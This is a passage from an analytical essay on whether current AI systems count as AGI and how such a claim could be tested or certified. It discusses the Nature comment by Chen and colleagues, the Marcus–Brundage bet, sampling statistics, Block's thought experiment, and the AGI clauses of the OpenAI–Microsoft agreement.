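The most careful version of the claim had appeared seven months earlier, in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. In it, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main steps. Chen and colleagues informally define a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can still recognize clear cases. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They think it unfair to demand a look inside a machine to check for understanding, because nobody does this with other people.

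Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues concluded that leading models had reached the first two tiers. The mathematical results of the following autumn arguably belong in the third, at least for that subject.

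They argue largely by removing requirements. They don't require a machine to be free of error or good at everything, because no person is. Slow learning doesn't disqualify a system either, since they consider a chess master who took ten years to reach that level just as good as one who took one. A system that only answers questions, like the Oracle of Delphi, could be intelligent without having goals of its own. They also point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

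Their standard amounts to breadth at a high level of skill. It leaves out efficiency, which is the whole of Chollet's definition, and it is lenient about reliability. The comparison with individual people is fair within limits, and it shows how often critics ask for more than any human could do. But the philosopher Daniel Story objects, in the discussion at Daily Nous, that someone who defines AGI by what humans can do can't then dismiss tasks that need a body as human-centred bias. Another commenter, nikolasdi, answers the point about human error. A philosophy professor can usually tell you where her knowledge is thin, so you know roughly which of her answers to check. Recent models are still poor at predicting which tasks they will fail.

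Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally implied flexible competence in new situations, with reliability and transfer, which high benchmark scores do not establish. They also discount AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, and say some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That part of the reply has aged badly, since the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. Their point about benchmarks has held up better, since the models with the best scores still fail at many freelance projects and office tasks.

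### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also questioned Huang's financial incentive. Marcus preferred a test he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, an optimist and policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

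In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
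| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Judges chosen by both men decide the outcome, and may take months to do so. They consider whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

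Marcus and Brundage accept success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Only six tasks are at the first two levels, so a system needs at least two from the third, which hardly any human could manage. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This objection would be decisive if the tasks were a minimum standard, but Marcus and Brundage offered them only as evidence. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a system could pass eight tasks while being unable to follow a film or learn a new game, which most adults can do.

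According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. By December, that claim was hard to defend for the last two because of the autumn's mathematical results, many of which had computer-checked proofs. The judges may still have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, how much human help is too much, and whether a system that checks its own new proofs could also check arbitrary older ones.

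### What a weakness rules out

A profile seems better suited to refuting a claim of AGI than to confirming one. Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind humans on any of their ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But they don't treat high scores on all ten as proof that a system does match it, because no practical human sample captures everything people can do. The list of faculties may also be incomplete.

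Whether a weakness rules out AGI depends on how AGI is defined. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. Nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence, but he needed care for the rest of his life and couldn't have done a job that required him to remember the previous week. If AGI means having a mind of broadly human ability, a system that scores zero for memory storage may still qualify. If it means being able to replace a typical employee, that system doesn't qualify unless something else substitutes for memory.

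Chen and colleagues reply that no single test definitively confirms general intelligence, but that evidence accumulates. This is right, but how much it accumulates depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent system is three times as likely as one that isn't to pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, three passes raise the chance to 75%. If the system passed all three for the same reason, say because its developer had trained it on that style of question, they count as a single pass and raise it only to 25%. AI models' scores are strongly correlated across benchmarks, so a long list of passes may be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent passes.

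### What a finite sample can prove

A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99 to the 300th power) of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Completing 300 tasks without a failure therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but is compatible with any lower rate. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure. On the task about proofs, Marcus and Brundage would accept 20 correct translations out of 20 as success, but a system that gets only 86% of proofs right would achieve that about one time in twenty.

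These calculations hold only for the kinds of task that the testers sampled. This seriously limits claims about generality, which depend more on how many kinds of task are tested than on how many questions are asked. If a system fails completely at 5% of all kinds of cognitive task, testers who pick ten kinds at random and ask 30 questions about each have a 60% chance of missing every weakness. If they instead ask one question about each of 300 kinds, the chance falls to about one in five million. In practice the risk is higher, because nobody has a list of all kinds of cognitive task to sample from. Testers choose from the kinds they have thought of, which developers have usually thought of too.

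Society can license doctors and pilots after a finite number of tests because examiners have seen generations of people pass the same exams and go on to practise, and a new doctor has much the same kind of brain as earlier ones. A new AI model has no such history, and its successor may arrive within weeks. Researchers could build a substitute for that history by checking how well a profile predicts results on kinds of task not used to make it. The ADeLe Team's predictions for unfamiliar tasks are a start, but they rank a pair of questions correctly 85% of the time, which is far below what a licence would need.

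### The machine that looks everything up

A deeper objection is that no amount of testing could be enough, because something with no intelligence can produce the right behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with its next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers who decided which conversations were sensible.

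At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises this objection to Chen and colleagues. He argues that it isn't biased to trust a person's answers more than a machine's, because people know that others have brains like their own, which is evidence about how those answers were produced. He compares this to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough unless the shopper knows that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

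The usual reply is that Block's machine couldn't exist. With five sensible choices for each word, there would be about 10^140 possible conversations of just 200 words, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any machine that could be built would have to work out most of its answers from general patterns, which is at least closer to what people mean by intelligence. Maudlin considers size irrelevant, since the example is meant to show that in principle a system can give good answers without being intelligent. He adds that an unintelligent system with mostly good answers needn't be so large, and cites language models as proof. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is itself in dispute.

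Block's example shows that no profile of behaviour can logically guarantee intelligence. Whether this matters depends on what the certificate is for. An employer who wants the work done has little reason to care about the mechanism, and Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore it. Someone deciding whether a machine has a mind would care a great deal. A novelty test wouldn't expose Block's machine, which has an answer stored for everything, but an efficiency test might, because Chollet's formula counts a system's prior knowledge against it and would give the machine a score of almost zero.

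Real systems raise a milder version of the problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while models still answered confidently. The researchers conclude that behaviour alone can't reveal whether the underlying process is sound. Yet they found this difference by observing behaviour, once they included cases with poor evidence. This suggests that a varied enough set of tests can detect many differences in mechanism, even if it could never detect Block's.

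### Criteria as training targets

If a standard for AGI were public, every developer would know what to train for. Developers already train for ordinary benchmarks, and the title of first certified AGI would be worth far more than a place on a leaderboard. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, for example, have been public since 2024.

Training for a test isn't always a problem. Driving instructors teach to the test, which is fine because the test consists largely of driving. If a company trained a system on all ten of the tasks and it then wrote excellent screenplays and sound legal briefs, those abilities would be real. But the training would undermine the inference that the system could also do an eleventh task, and the ten tasks are evidence of generality only if that inference holds. Success on a published task is therefore good evidence that a system can do that task, but not much evidence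 that it can do others.

Examiners could instead invent tasks on the day, as judges in a Turing test do with their questions. Developers would then have to prepare for everything, which is roughly what generality means. But different systems would face different exams, and somebody would have to give the same new tasks to people before anyone knew what a good score was. The examiners would also need a rule for when to stop, because a search that continues until it finds a failure will never certify anything. Walsh's challenge to find something trivial that Astra can't do is a good way to look for gaps, but people fail at trivial things too, as optical illusions show.

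### Which system gets the certificate

A certificate also has to identify the system it covers, and the evidence about "Astra" comes from several different setups. Its two most impressive results on ARC-AGI-3, a near-perfect score and finishing in fewer moves than people, come from separate runs with different reasoning settings, and neither run used the standard harness. When Astra could also write and run its own programs, ARC Prize treated the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

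Some of the evidence concerns a model other than Astra. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, while Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. Brockman's phrase "the AGI era" avoids this difficulty because an era can include any number of models, but that also makes the claim impossible to test.

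The natural solution is to certify a whole system, with its tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They point out that human brains have modules too. But "system" can be defined very broadly. Suppose a company puts ten specialist models behind one chat window, the kind of bundle the I-athlon's designers wanted to exclude. Users would see a single product that passes ten tests. Marcus and Brundage rule out "10 completely separate systems" but allow some tailoring to each task, because people also study before they write a screenplay.

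A stricter rule would fix the entire setup before the exam, including the models, tools, settings, memory and budget, and let nobody change it between tasks. The ten specialists could still enter, but only if their own program chose among them. A transfer test would then show whether they are more than a collection of separate systems. If they are, something learned while drafting contracts should help later with a related kind of task, even if a different specialist handles it. Astra's results don't meet this standard. A certificate also wouldn't last long. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the September results don't establish what the new version can do.

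### Where to draw the line

The concept of AGI has vague borders even for people who agree on a definition. If a system that can do 95% of cognitive tasks qualifies, it seems odd to refuse one that can do 94.9%, and repeating that step eventually admits a calculator. Chen and colleagues accept this vagueness and rely on clear cases. That approach rules out calculators but doesn't help much with Astra, which does very well on some criteria and falls short on others, the kind of case where people's intuitions differ. Musser concludes that anyone who draws a precise line has simply decided that "enough is enough".

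Huxiu argues that the controversy over Astra shows it isn't AGI, because the controversy would have disappeared if a system had really crossed the threshold. This would follow only if everyone judged by the same standard. Maudlin wouldn't call a machine intelligent merely because of its answers, however good they became, while Agüera y Arcas was satisfied by the chatbots of 2023. They could go on disagreeing about systems much better than Astra.

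An arbitrary cutoff can still be useful. People don't suddenly mature at eighteen, but lawmakers have to set some voting age, and a date of birth is easy to check. They can defend eighteen because they know what the cutoff is for and can weigh the harm of setting it too low against the harm of setting it too high. Pass marks for AGI can't be defended this way until someone specifies what follows from passing.

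### Dropping the question

Some critics would rather abandon the question than look for a better test. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that pursuing AGI creates an illusion of consensus, because people who mean different things by the term appear to share an aim. They also think it makes choices about values look like technical ones and lets researchers put off hard decisions because they expect a general system to handle them. They recommend setting specific goals, accepting that there will be many, and involving more people in choosing them.

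*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, disputes some details of the argument but objects more to the question itself. Altman has come close to the same conclusion. He recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, even though it remains his company's mission.

Dropping the term "AGI" would remove a lot of confusion, and little science depends on it, since researchers can study transfer or reliability without deciding where AGI begins. But critics can't stop executives from using the term, and when an executive does, a profile lets other people say exactly what the evidence lacks. The AGI Society did this by listing the proposed tests next to the results, without settling on a definition.

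### Certifying for a purpose

OpenAI made one formal classification of Astra that September, for cybersecurity risk rather than AGI. Axios reports that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety tests when it saw that Astra might reach the threshold, and it limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold is also somewhat vague, and OpenAI assessed its own model. But the company specified the danger and what would follow if a model reached the threshold, so people could argue about whether the evidence was good enough.

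The same approach works for ordinary jobs. Suppose a shop wants to certify an agent to handle refund requests of up to $200, with an error rate of no more than 1%. It can draw 300 requests at random from its records, and if the agent makes no mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The shop would probably want a larger sample, because an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would handle all 300 without a mistake only 22% of the time. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the model, its tools or the mix of requests changed.

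Most of the objections to certifying AGI do not apply to a certificate for a single job. The shop can sample the tasks that matter, training the agent on refunds is a good idea, and nobody needs to know whether it has a mind. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that a cognitive profile cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do. But a hundred such certificates would still not certify general intelligence, because they would cover only the hundred jobs that somebody had thought to test.

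### The panel that was going to decide

For a few months, OpenAI and Microsoft had a plan to certify AGI for their own purposes. Huxiu traces the plan to Microsoft's first investment in 2019. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology that came after. The contract didn't clearly define AGI. In 2023, the companies added a second trigger, which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI's systems could generate around $100 billion in profits.

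When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. This answered one objection, that OpenAI would be judging its own work when it stood to gain from a yes and Microsoft from a no. It also gave the AGI threshold a practical purpose. Courts regularly decide what counts as "reasonable" without a philosophical theory of reasonableness, and a panel could have done something similar for AGI, with a verdict that bound only the two companies. But the panel's independence wouldn't have settled which definition to use. Experts who agreed with Chollet and experts who agreed with the Charter could have read the same profile and voted differently.

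The panel never had to deal with this. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. In April they amended the agreement again and replaced the AGI triggers with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. At the Astra briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.
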